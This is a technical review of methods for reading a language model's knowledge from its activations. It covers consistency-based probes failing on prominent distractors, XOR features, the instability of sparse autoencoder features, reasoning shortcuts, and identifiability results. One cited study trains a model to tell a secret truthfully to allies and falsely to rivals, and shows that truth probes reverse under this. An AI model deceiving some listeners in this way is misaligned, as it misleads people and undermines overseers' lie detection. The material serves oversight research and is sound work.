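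In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, showed the review, gave her randomly chosen verdict, and asked "What do you think?" All three unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's verdict accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time the CCS runs agreed with one another. Logistic regression still predicted the sentiment, so the activations did contain it.

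Stating Alice's opinion once was enough to make the methods learn readouts that predicted it in the other two models, but had only a weak effect in the instruction-tuned model. There, the prompt had to repeat her opinion in several forms ("She says it's clearly positive") before the readouts predicted it, and CCS still varied between runs.

The third experiment removed the stated verdict, so a readout could no longer succeed just by matching words. It used DBpedia, a collection of short texts in 14 categories, and the task was to choose which of two categories fitted each text. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer for the text being tested. Half of the texts were about companies.

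On the texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs for Chinchilla gave Alice's answer, and these same runs did well on the other texts. Her answer is the correct answer XOR "the text is about a company", so these runs had found an XOR with a plain meaning. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and the instruction-tuned model was accurate throughout. For T5-11B, CCS seemed to detect little more than whether a text was about a company, even with the ordinary prompt.

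The fourth experiment varied only the instructions, with no added distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Results for Chinchilla were poor with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". For the other two models, the differences between prompts were less systematic. Without labels, a researcher could not tell which prompt had worked best.

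### The most prominent feature

Farquhar's group concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Plots of the first three principal components fit this explanation. When the prompt mentioned Alice, the points formed two large groups according to her opinion, each with subgroups for sentiment.

The explanation also accounts for a case where the distractor failed. When the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to the DBpedia texts, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer, because it lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the added word lay along the second.

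A fifth experiment measured how often CCS and PCA agreed. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict for every model and dataset tested. Since PCA has no term for logical consistency, the researchers took this as a sign that the consistency term in CCS contributes little. But two methods that both detected truth imperfectly would probably also agree more often than independent errors would predict, since they would tend to fail on the same hard questions.

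Schouten and Bloem traced the tendency to find prominent features to the confidence loss. They also compared the readouts' directions with the principal components of the activations. On IMDb, readouts trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. Readouts trained with only the consistency loss had almost none of their length along the leading components.

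But CCS does not always choose the most prominent direction. For Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem also measured how well single components of the differences classified statements, using the activation at the final full stop.

| Accuracy (%) | First component | Best of the first five | CCS, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 51 | 97 (second) | 98 |
| Comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 92 |
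| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 (first) | 88 |

On the first three datasets, PCA would have returned a direction almost unrelated to truth, while CCS found a good one. A better description of CCS is that it searches for directions that give the two texts in a pair opposite scores, and tends to find a prominent one. The consistency term is therefore more useful than the agreement with PCA suggests, but it doesn't protect against a prominent distractor that also gives the two texts opposite scores.

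Two later studies found the same weakness. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random, using a character's approval, extra punctuation or a change of tense. Performance fell most for the most prominent marks.

They also used political statements that people had labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and told the model in the prompt which of the two to judge. Most methods, including some that only prompt the model and read its answer, tracked political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. On online comments, these methods tracked toxicity even when the prompt specified another feature, such as sexual explicitness.

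*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that a distractor can build up gradually. CCS usually labelled questions better than chance when no conversation preceded them. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation, and it was unreliable even on unrelated factual questions.

### Checks for a new method

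The paper's modified prompts can be used to test any new method. A researcher adds a feature unrelated to the right answer, then measures how well the readout predicts both the feature and the answer. Accuracy alone can miss that a method has picked up the added feature. PCA, for example, scored well on the company texts even though its leading components still separated them from the other texts.

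In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a method that claims to find what a model knows:

- The features it finds are not also associated with properties other than knowledge.
- They identify what this particular model knows, and not knowledge in general, which could belong to a character the model is simulating.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Burns had hoped that only a few features in a network would behave like truth, so that people could check them one by one. The post argues that there may be very many, because its authors expect very capable models to simulate many other agents and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. The paper adds that a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The post's authors would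 change their minds if someone showed that a network encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, found a loss whose logic singles out the network's own knowledge, or devised an objective way to tell whether that knowledge was among the features recovered.

They were more than 95 percent confident that CCS will not directly help to align AI systems, and about 70 percent confident that the wider family of consistency methods will not. They also tried to make CCS reveal the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got inconsistent readouts with low accuracy. The evidence that these methods find the beliefs of simulated characters is therefore weaker than the evidence that they find prominent words and stated opinions.

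### Do networks represent arbitrary XORs?

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, found the banana result puzzling because a readout that detects "Banana" gives both texts in a pair the same output. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied in the post's discussion that the readout must detect "ends in Banana" XOR "the stated answer is negative", which has its own direction that subtracting the averages does not remove.

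Marks doubted that a network would represent an XOR that was not useful to it, and tested this in January 2024. The test used statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar", and their negations. Half of the statements, each with its negation, began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks took activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, used labels to fit readouts on 80 percent of the data, and tested them on the rest.

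The readouts recovered "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not" almost perfectly, although it is hard to see why a model would need this bit. The XORs were readable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every variation Marks tried, even after Marks subtracted the average activation separately for plain and negated statements, which prevents a linear readout from detecting "contains not" by itself.

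As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys the structure learned in training. From the results, Marks concluded that the XORs were not just an accident of high-dimensional random computation. Some readouts of the shuffled network scored well below 50 percent because, in a small balanced dataset, a chance correlation between a word and the label in the training part must reverse in the test part. To address this flaw, Marks ran a second version of the experiment with 10,000 generated texts.

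### Readouts trained while one feature is constant

If networks represent XORs this freely, readouts trained with labels have a problem too. If Alice says "negative" in every training text, the labels fit A and A XOR B equally well, but the two are opposites in texts where she says "positive". Marks argued that a readout trained only on the "negative" texts should fail on the "positive" ones, because it relies on both A and A XOR B.

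How badly it fails depends on how prominent the two features are. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 times the length of its direction in the activations, and the two directions are perpendicular. Training with either logistic regression or the difference of means then gives each direction a weight proportional to its length. The table shows the resulting scores for a positive review, and the scores for a negative review have the opposite sign.

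| Length for A | Length for A XOR B | Score with B as in training | Score after B changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −8 |

If A and the XOR have equal lengths, their contributions cancel and the readout can do no better than chance. If A is more prominent, the readout still works, but with a smaller margin. If the XOR is more prominent, the readout is always wrong, even though it was perfect in training.

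Marks's own data mostly fit the second row. A truth readout trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:". Whether a statement contained "not" lay along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, but the XOR of the two became visible only from the sixth component onward. A readout trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones.

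The third row also occurs in practice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The rewarded answer is therefore the secret bit XOR "the listener is a rival". A readout of the secret bit trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with rivals. A readout trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it had about twice as much data.

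At earlier layers, the readout trained only on allies could still recover the secret bit from conversations with rivals. The XOR dominated near the output, where the model has to represent the answer it is about to give. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit, the readout did not reverse. So whether the secret bit or the XOR is more prominent can depend on the layer and on what the model has learned to do.

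### Why XORs might be readable but faint

Shah expected a systematic difference between basic features, which a network computes because they are useful, and features derived from them. Most XORs are of little use to a network, so training should devote less capacity to them. Shah allowed that a particular XOR might be basic. For instance, "contains not" reverses a statement's meaning, so a model may well need to combine it with other features.

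If the signal fades with each further combination, XORs of two features may be readable while XORs of ten are not. This would also answer the objection that there are far too many possible XORs for a network to give each its own strong direction.

Participants in the debate proposed several sources for the faint signal:

- **Interference:** The network may compute A slightly differently when B is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both features. If the difference is systematic, a readout can use it to recover the XOR.
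- **Many weak correlates:** A network has many features that depend a little on A and B together, and a readout can add them up. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, but thought it surprising that such signals would give nearly perfect accuracy.
- **Computing in advance:** Early layers don't know what later layers will need, so a network may have learned to compute many combinations and leave most of them unused.

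A toy model gives some support to the idea that XORs are a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to output "A and B" for every pair among 100 input bits, with three bits active at a time. Each hidden unit learned to give each input a weight of about 0.1 or about −0.25, in no apparent pattern. The units therefore fall into four groups according to the weights they give any two inputs A and B. The table shows each group's approximate output, ignoring the other inputs.

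| A | B | Positive weight on both | Positive on A only | Positive on B only | Negative on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout of these four outputs can give any function of A and B. Weights of (4, 2.67, −4, −2.67) give A, and weights of (0, 6.67, 6.67, −13.33) give A XOR B, which the network never had to compute. The squared weights sum to about 46 for A and 267 for the XOR, so a penalty on squared weights favours A. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights can sometimes favour the XOR.

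The penalty also helps with the constant-feature problem. If B is 0 throughout training, the smallest weights that separate A = 1 from A = 0 are proportional to (2, 2, −1, −1). They give scores of 0.6 and 0.1 in training, so the natural threshold is 0.35. When B becomes 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.15, and the readout still classifies both cases correctly.

Newgas got a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values, which seems to conflict with Marks's result from the shuffled LLaMA. But the toy network receives the bits directly, whereas in the shuffled LLaMA they first had to pass through many scrambled layers. Random computation may be enough to make an XOR readable once A and B are clearly represented.

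### Do repeated runs find the same features?

CCS with "Banana" and "Shed" gave different readouts from different starting weights. Sparse autoencoders could have the same problem on a larger scale, since they learn thousands of features at once without labels. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, and varied only the initial weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

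Two features counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. By this measure, 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder.

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Average number active | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
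|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 32 strongest | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the 64 strongest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

For the main type, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Features also seem to be less stable in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 percent of features had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 55 percent did when it had 32,768.

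The unstable features were active less often and mattered less to the reconstruction. Their automatic explanations mentioned parts of words more than three times as often as those of stable features. The unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region along different axes, much as ICA can't be used to determine the rotation of Gaussian sources. When they built artificial data with 20 features packed into two dimensions, autoencoders recovered the two-dimensional region but not the individual features.

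An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one common type reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2 percent of its features closely matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, the share of matching features rose to 29 percent. For a second type, it rose from 28 to 47 percent.

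Repeated runs are therefore a useful check on a claim about any single feature, because they can reveal a problem that plausible explanations miss. When Gerasimov's group trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Agreement between runs with different seeds shows that the objective and the data determine which feature is found, but not that it is the intended one. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, the CCS runs on Chinchilla agreed with one another, but they had learned to predict her opinion instead of the intended feature.

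### Is prominence a usable guide?

Independence and logical consistency cannot distinguish between the many recodings that satisfy them equally well, but prominence often can. Most of these recodings would need XORs of unrelated features, which networks seem to represent faintly if at all, so a readout with a penalty on its weights is unlikely to learn one. This probably explains why readouts trained on labels so often transfer to texts where something that was constant in the training data has changed.

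It is a much poorer guide when two candidates are both useful to the network. Shah pointed out that "true according to Alice" is very different from "true XOR banana", because keeping track of what people in a text believe helps a model predict the text. Marks largely agreed, and thought researchers might be able to deal with features like "true according to Alice" because there are not too many of them. Arbitrary combinations would be too numerous to manage if they were equally prominent.

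Prominence also depends on the dataset. Whether a text is in English accounts for no variation in a collection of English reviews, but a great deal in one that is half Spanish. Researchers can therefore make sentiment prominent by choosing texts that differ in little else, as ordinary film reviews roughly do. But they must know what to hold constant, and that knowledge is a form of supervision even without labels. For questions whose answers nobody knows, the most prominent feature could be a pattern in the wording or a shared human misconception without anyone noticing.

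Shah preferred to keep the contrast pairs and linear readouts but to train them with labels almost always. The experiments support that choice wherever reliable labels exist. In the tests with Alice, readouts trained with labels recovered the review's sentiment from the same activations in which unsupervised training found Alice's verdict, because her verdict was more prominent.

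## How much supervision, and which constraints, select the intended concepts?

When several readouts satisfy an objective equally well, extra information helps only by ruling some of them out, so its value depends on how many remain. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and a coin flip decides Alice's verdict. An objective that rewards confident, balanced answers leaves six candidates: the review's sentiment, Alice's verdict, the XOR of the two, and the opposite of each. If a person labels one review for sentiment, three of the six fit the label.

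| Review | Alice says | Label | Candidates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | A, B, A XOR B |
| positive | negative | 1 | A, not B, A XOR B |
| negative | positive | 0 | A, not B, not (A XOR B) |
| positive | positive | 1 | A, B, not (A XOR B) |

Two labels are enough to single out A, the review's sentiment, if the two reviews have the same sentiment and Alice gives them opposite verdicts (B). A is then the only candidate that fits both labels. A and A XOR B give the same answer on every review that Alice calls negative, so even a thousand labels on such reviews would not distinguish them, but one label on a review she calls positive would. Ten labelled reviews chosen at random fail to single out A only about 4 times in 1,000.

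The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Twenty fair, independent bits have about two million XORs, counting their negations, and each label on a randomly chosen input rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 30 labels, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is about 1 in 500. Fitting an affine readout from scratch takes far more labels, because a readout with thousands of weights can match many different labellings. Labels are most useful when another constraint has already reduced the candidates to a list.

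### Reasoning shortcuts

A researcher who can't label a concept may know a rule that links it to something easier to label. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network turns the camera image into concepts, a fixed rule turns the concepts into "stop" or "go", and the training labels give only the correct decision. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes every decision correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency.

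A reasoning shortcut is a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the intended concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the shortcuts for a small example. The input has three bits, and the label is their parity, g₁ XOR g₂ XOR g₃. Four of the eight combinations have parity 0 and four have parity 1.

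The network can report any combination as any of the four with the same parity, and the rule will still give the right label. With four choices for each of eight combinations, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 perfect solutions, and only one reports the intended bits. In general, if S_y is the set of combinations with label y, the number of solutions is

∏_y |S_y|^|S_y|.

This counts only solutions that give each combination one definite answer. Mixtures of them can also fit perfectly.

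Adding a loss for reconstructing the input forces the network to give each combination a distinct encoding, which reduces the count to 4! × 4! = 576. Marconato and colleagues trained small networks on this task and found shortcuts both with and without the reconstruction loss.

Concept labels reduce the count further. Here each label gives all three bits for one combination.

| Combinations labelled for each parity | Rule only | Rule and reconstruction |
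|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With reconstruction, six labelled combinations are enough, because the last one for each parity follows by elimination. The number of labels needed roughly doubles with each added bit, and for 20 bits it would be close to a million. The earlier estimate of 30 labels was lower because it covered only XORs, whereas this count covers any function of the bits, including ones with no pattern.

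Training data that cover more of the eight combinations can also help. If one combination never appears in training, the network can output any of the eight for it, which doubles the count. Complete data reduce the count to 65,536 but no lower.

In other tasks, more varied training data can remove every shortcut. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and the only training sums are 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. The network can get both sums right by misreading 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 rules this out. Adding a second task that asks for products also rules it out, because the network would compute 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and answer 1 instead of 0. In a similar experiment with three kinds of model, Marconato and colleagues found that the learned digits scored 0 out of 100 after training on sums alone, but at least 98 after training on sums and products together.

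### Processing each concept separately

A restriction on the network can remove more shortcuts than labels do. In the parity example, suppose the network must compute each reported bit from the matching input bit alone. It can then only copy, reverse or ignore that bit. Ignoring a bit makes some labels wrong, and reversing bits preserves parity only if the network reverses exactly two. That leaves four solutions. If the network must also use the same function for all three bits, it can't reverse exactly two, so only the intended solution of copying every bit remains.

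Marconato and colleagues tested separate processing on 30 successful runs of each of the three kinds of model. No run with separate processing learned a shortcut, whereas without it every run on the parity task did, as did 83 to 100 percent of runs on sums of two digits.

For film reviews, a researcher could fit the sentiment readout to activations from the review alone, before the model reads Alice's sentence. If her verdict is chosen by a fair coin flip, no function of those activations can predict whether she is wrong better than chance. This method requires no labels, but the researcher must know where in the text each concept appears.

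Separate processing was not enough to select the intended concepts when the training data were biased. In another experiment, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each either all even or all odd, so the models could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. No single remedy worked for all three kinds of model. Combining concept labels with a penalty that spreads predictions evenly over the digits gave them concept scores of 88, 99 and 42 out of 100.

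Shortcuts also appeared in real driving scenes described by 21 binary concepts. Without concept labels, one model scored 71 for driving decisions but 39 for concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the decision score to 68.

### When the model also learns the rule

In practice, the rule from concepts to labels may be unknown too. Suppose a website flags every review that Alice gets wrong, so the flag is A XOR B. If the model must output two bits whose XOR gives the flag, and the bits must retain all the information in A and B, the only four solutions are A and B in either order, with or without swapping 0 and 1 in both bits. But if the model also learns the rule, it can output A XOR B and B and learn that the flag equals the first bit. This predicts the flag perfectly with a simpler rule.

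Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call such solutions joint reasoning shortcuts. When the task is to predict whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it. They prove that if no joint shortcut with definite answers exists, every perfectly trained model has the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless changes. The proof assumes that the learned rule can't become more confident by spreading probability over several concepts.

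They then trained a model on pairs of digits that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. One shortcut records each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracts the second value from the first. It works on all the training pairs but fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are for predicting whether the sum is odd.

| Labels for concepts | Labels for the rule | Familiar kinds of pair | Even, then odd |
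|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All these models processed the two digits separately, so that restriction, which had worked well with a fixed rule, was no longer enough. In further tests, neither the concepts nor the rule improved with reconstruction, spreading predictions evenly or contrastive training (which teaches a model to treat altered copies of an image alike), even in combination, although contrastive training stopped the model from merging different digits into one concept.

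### A few labels after unsupervised training

Another option is to generate candidates with unsupervised training and then use a few labels to choose among them. In 2020, after their 2019 impossibility result, Locatello and colleagues studied what a small number of labels could add.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, analyse the matching step. They assume that unsupervised training has already produced d numbers, each of which depends on only one concept, but that nobody knows which number belongs to which concept. Their method predicts each labelled concept from all d numbers, with a penalty that favours using only one of them, and then finds the best one-to-one matching. To estimate the relation between a concept and its number to within an error E, it is enough to have

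n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

labelled examples. Here σ is the noise in the labels, p is the number of terms used to describe each learned number, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and c depends on how strongly the learned numbers are correlated. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of d, much as it did for the twenty bits.

The proof requires correlations below about 0.07 between the learned numbers, but the method also worked at higher correlations in experiments. A more important requirement is that the unsupervised stage has succeeded. The table gives the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong number.

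| Labelled examples | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated data, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Images of 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are methods for the unsupervised stage. The first two rows use the same simulated data, so the difference between 20 labels and several thousand comes from how well the unsupervised stage separated the concepts. A correct match doesn't guarantee a good readout. With 10,000 labels, the matched numbers explained 77 percent of the variation in the concepts for DMS-VAE, but 28 percent for iVAE.

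### Datasets selected for a concept

A researcher may be unable to label individual examples but still be able to collect a dataset in which a concept is more common, such as reviews from a fan site. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, study what such collections can identify. They treat a concept as a weighted sum a·z of hidden quantities z, and a selected dataset as the result of keeping examples for which a noisy measurement of a·z equals a chosen value b. If p(z) is the original distribution and q is the distribution of the measurement noise, the selected distribution is proportional to

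p(z) q(b − a·z).

They prove that n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n concepts, apart from order, scale and a constant shift. One dataset is unselected, and the other n + 1 are selected for one or more concepts. In the paper's example of a system with 1,000 hidden quantities, earlier methods that aimed to recover every quantity would need about 1,000 datasets, whereas identifying five chosen concepts takes seven.

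The saving comes from comparing selected data with unselected data. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions is

−(a·z)²/(2σ²) + b(a·z)/σ² + constant.

Hidden quantities that played no part in the selection cancel out. A classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets can therefore learn a·z.

Unlike ICA, the theorem allows the concepts to depend on one another in any way in the original data. It assumes that different values of the hidden quantities always produce different data and that the data vary smoothly with these values. It also requires, for any two concepts, a dataset selected for the first but not the second. To identify a review's sentiment and Alice's enthusiasm, for example, the researcher could use an unselected dataset, one selected for sentiment, one selected for enthusiasm, and one selected for both at levels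 different from those in the previous two.

The theorem covers graded quantities, but the same approach can also identify A and B as the intended pair when both are fair bits in the first dataset. Suppose a second dataset has 80 percent positive reviews, while Alice still flips a coin. A is no longer fair, so B and A XOR B are now dependent, which rules out that pair. A and A XOR B remain independent because B is still fair. In a third dataset, half the reviews are positive but Alice says "positive" 80 percent of the time, so A and A XOR B become dependent and are ruled out too. Only A and B are independent in all three datasets.

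The method identifies whatever concept governed the selection. If the second dataset instead contained mostly reviews that Alice got wrong, A and B would be the dependent pair. The researcher doesn't need to know which reviews are positive, but does need to know that the selection depended on sentiment and not on Alice's mistakes.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts, where the learned and true concepts had average correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. They also steered a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 25.7 to 29.5 percent. But they used labelled pairs of true and false answers and assumed the model already had a direction for truth, so this experiment didn't test how many datasets are required.

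*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts many results of this type into one form. For each condition a, such as a selected dataset, it compares the distribution of the concepts c with their distribution under a reference condition a₀, using the difference log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀). If two models fit all the observed conditions, some recoding of the concepts turns one model into the other and preserves this difference for every observed condition. The concepts are identifiable when only harmless recodings preserve all these differences. The two models agree about a new condition exactly when the recoding preserves the difference for that condition too.

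### Pairs that differ in few concepts

The contrast pairs in CCS differ in one known way. A weaker requirement is that the two members of a pair differ in only a few concepts, which need not be labeled. Sparse shift autoencoders apply this idea to language models by reconstructing the difference between a pair's activations from as few active units as possible.

In the two-number example, pairs that differ only in the review have a difference of ±(2, 0), and pairs that differ only in the verdict have ±(1, 2). If the autoencoder's units stand for these two directions, each pair needs one active unit. If they stand for (2, 0) and (3, 2), a pair that differs only in the verdict needs two, because (1, 2) = (3, 2) − (2, 0). A penalty on active units therefore favours the intended directions. But if the review and the verdict always changed together, from both negative to both positive or back,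 every difference would be ±(3, 2) and the method would find only the blended direction.

A count of the concepts that change shows what the pairs must contain:

| What differs within the pair | A and B | A XOR B and B | A and A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Verdict only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If a collection has equal numbers of the first two kinds of pair, the set {A, B} needs an average of one change per pair, while the other sets need 1.5. With only the first kind, {A, B} ties with {A XOR B, B}. The equal mix favours {A, B} even when both bits are fair, so sparse changes can break ties that independence can't. However, each column has the same numbers in a different order, so the choice depends entirely on which changes are common. The researcher therefore needs a reason to believe that pairs usually differ in only one intended concept.

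*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares classes of examples instead of individual pairs. In its example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtles' concepts, and "shell" from the sharks' concepts. It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body". Separating those two would require another class that has only one of them.

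They prove that such comparisons work without assuming a particular form for the concepts or the process that generates the data. The learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does, and the data must vary enough. The guarantee can hold for some concepts even if the classes are too similar to identify others. But the researcher must know each example's class, and the proof assumes that concepts have smooth distributions rather than binary values.

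*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that require neither pairs nor classes. One assumes that small changes in different concepts affect different pixels of an image, as when one concept controls a bird's wings and another its head. Under this assumption, the concepts can be correlated in any way. The network's activations must contain each concept as a direction and stay the same when the image changes in ways unrelated to the concepts. In experiments, the methods matched the true concepts up to 29 percent better than competing ones.

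By analogy, changing A rewrites the review and changing B rewrites Alice's sentence. Changing B while keeping "Alice is wrong" (A XOR B) fixed would require rewriting both the review and the sentence, so the pair (A XOR B, B) wouldn't meet the condition. Like separate processing, this assumption is about where the concepts appear in the input.

### Removing a distracting feature before fitting

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, propose a repair for unsupervised methods such as CCS, which tend to find prominent features other than truth. The method has four steps:

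1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group similar averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately by subtracting their average and scaling them to unit variance.
4. Fit an unsupervised readout to the results.

Suppose half the pairs end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". Within a pair, the difference between the two activations might be (±1, 3) for "Banana" and (±1, −3) for "Shed", where the sign of the first entry depends on the right answer. The average difference across the whole dataset is (0, 0), so subtracting it leaves the larger second entry unchanged. Subtracting the average within the "Banana" cluster, (0, 3), leaves (±1, 0), which depends only on the right answer.

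The table gives accuracy on review sentiment for Mistral-7B.

| Accuracy | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The researcher doesn't need to know that the distracting feature is there. But the feature must be prominent enough to determine the clusters, and the averages must contain no information about the right answer. Film reviews could break the second condition, because both texts in a pair contain the same review. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every pair in a cluster would have the same right answer, and step 3 would remove the information that the readout needs.

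The method also does not remove features that combine the right answer with the distraction. If it separated the examples perfectly by Alice's opinion, a readout could no longer fit her opinion but could still fit "Alice is wrong". The good results suggest that this combination was less prominent than sentiment in most of the models' activations.

Clustering made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues varied the instructions instead of adding a distraction. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 to 0.76 without clustering, depending on the prompt, and 0.65 to 0.76 with it. They conclude that the method doesn't separate the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. They also found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the experiment about Alice's dislike of capitalism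 on any of three models.

### Fixing a direction during training

Someone who trains the network can decide in advance where a concept will go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this for the colour red in small autoencoders that compressed colours into four or five numbers. The network scaled each activation z to length 1, and for labelled red examples the loss included

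1 − z·v,

where v was a fixed direction of length 1. This term is zero when the activation points exactly along v. A second term pushed different colours apart. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label "red", less than 0.1 percent.

After training, removing the component along v raised the average squared error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network output grey instead. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0. Permanently deleting the weights for the red dimension also damaged the output for cyan, red's opposite, until Fraser and Wielopolski added a loss that kept other colours out of that dimension.

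Anchoring removes the need to search for a direction, but it must be done during training. It also required hand-tuned training schedules, and the reported networks were the most selective of the best candidates from 60 runs. Colours have clear boundaries and a simple geometry, so these results are only weak evidence that the method would work for sentiment in a language model. Anchoring also can't distinguish A from A XOR B if Alice says "negative" in every labelled review.

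### What a researcher must know in advance

These constraints all replace some labels with another kind of knowledge.

| Constraint | What the researcher must know | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a few examples | The concept's value on cases where the candidates differ | The list of candidates omits the concept |
| Fixed rule | How the concepts determine an outcome, and the outcome for each example | Several combinations give the same outcome |
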